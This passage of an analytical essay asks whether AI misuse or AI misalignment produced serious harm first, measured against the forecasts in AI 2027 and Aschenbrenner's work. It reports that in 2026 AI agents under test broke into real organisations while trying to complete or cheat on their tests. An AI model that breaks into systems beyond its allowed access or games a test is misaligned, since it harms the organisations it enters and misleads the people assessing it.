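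Whether misuse or misalignment came first in reality depends on how serious an incident has to be to count. Chatbots were misbehaving in public by 2023, but did little damage. In the summer of 2026, companies disclosed that AI agents had broken into real organisations during tests, and that autumn British and American agencies warned of growing attacks by people using AI. Hackers had used AI before then, so the warnings do not show when serious misuse began. The public record is also lopsided, because AI companies search their own models' logs and publish some of what they find, while criminals try to hide how they work.

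In *AI 2027*, no AI attacks an outside company on its own initiative during 2026. With the break-ins, misaligned behaviour with real victims came earlier than in the story, although the agents were trying to complete or cheat on a test and had no known plan to take power.

The scenarios never forecast that a major act of misuse would happen first, even though they discuss misuse before misalignment. Terrorists never carry out a biological attack in *AI 2027*, and Aschenbrenner expected the worst misuse to come after AI had automated research. Both works could be right about automated research even if the next disaster is a terrorist attack. But such an attack would count against the assumption in *AI 2027* that safeguards and secrecy prevent the worst misuse until the crossover.
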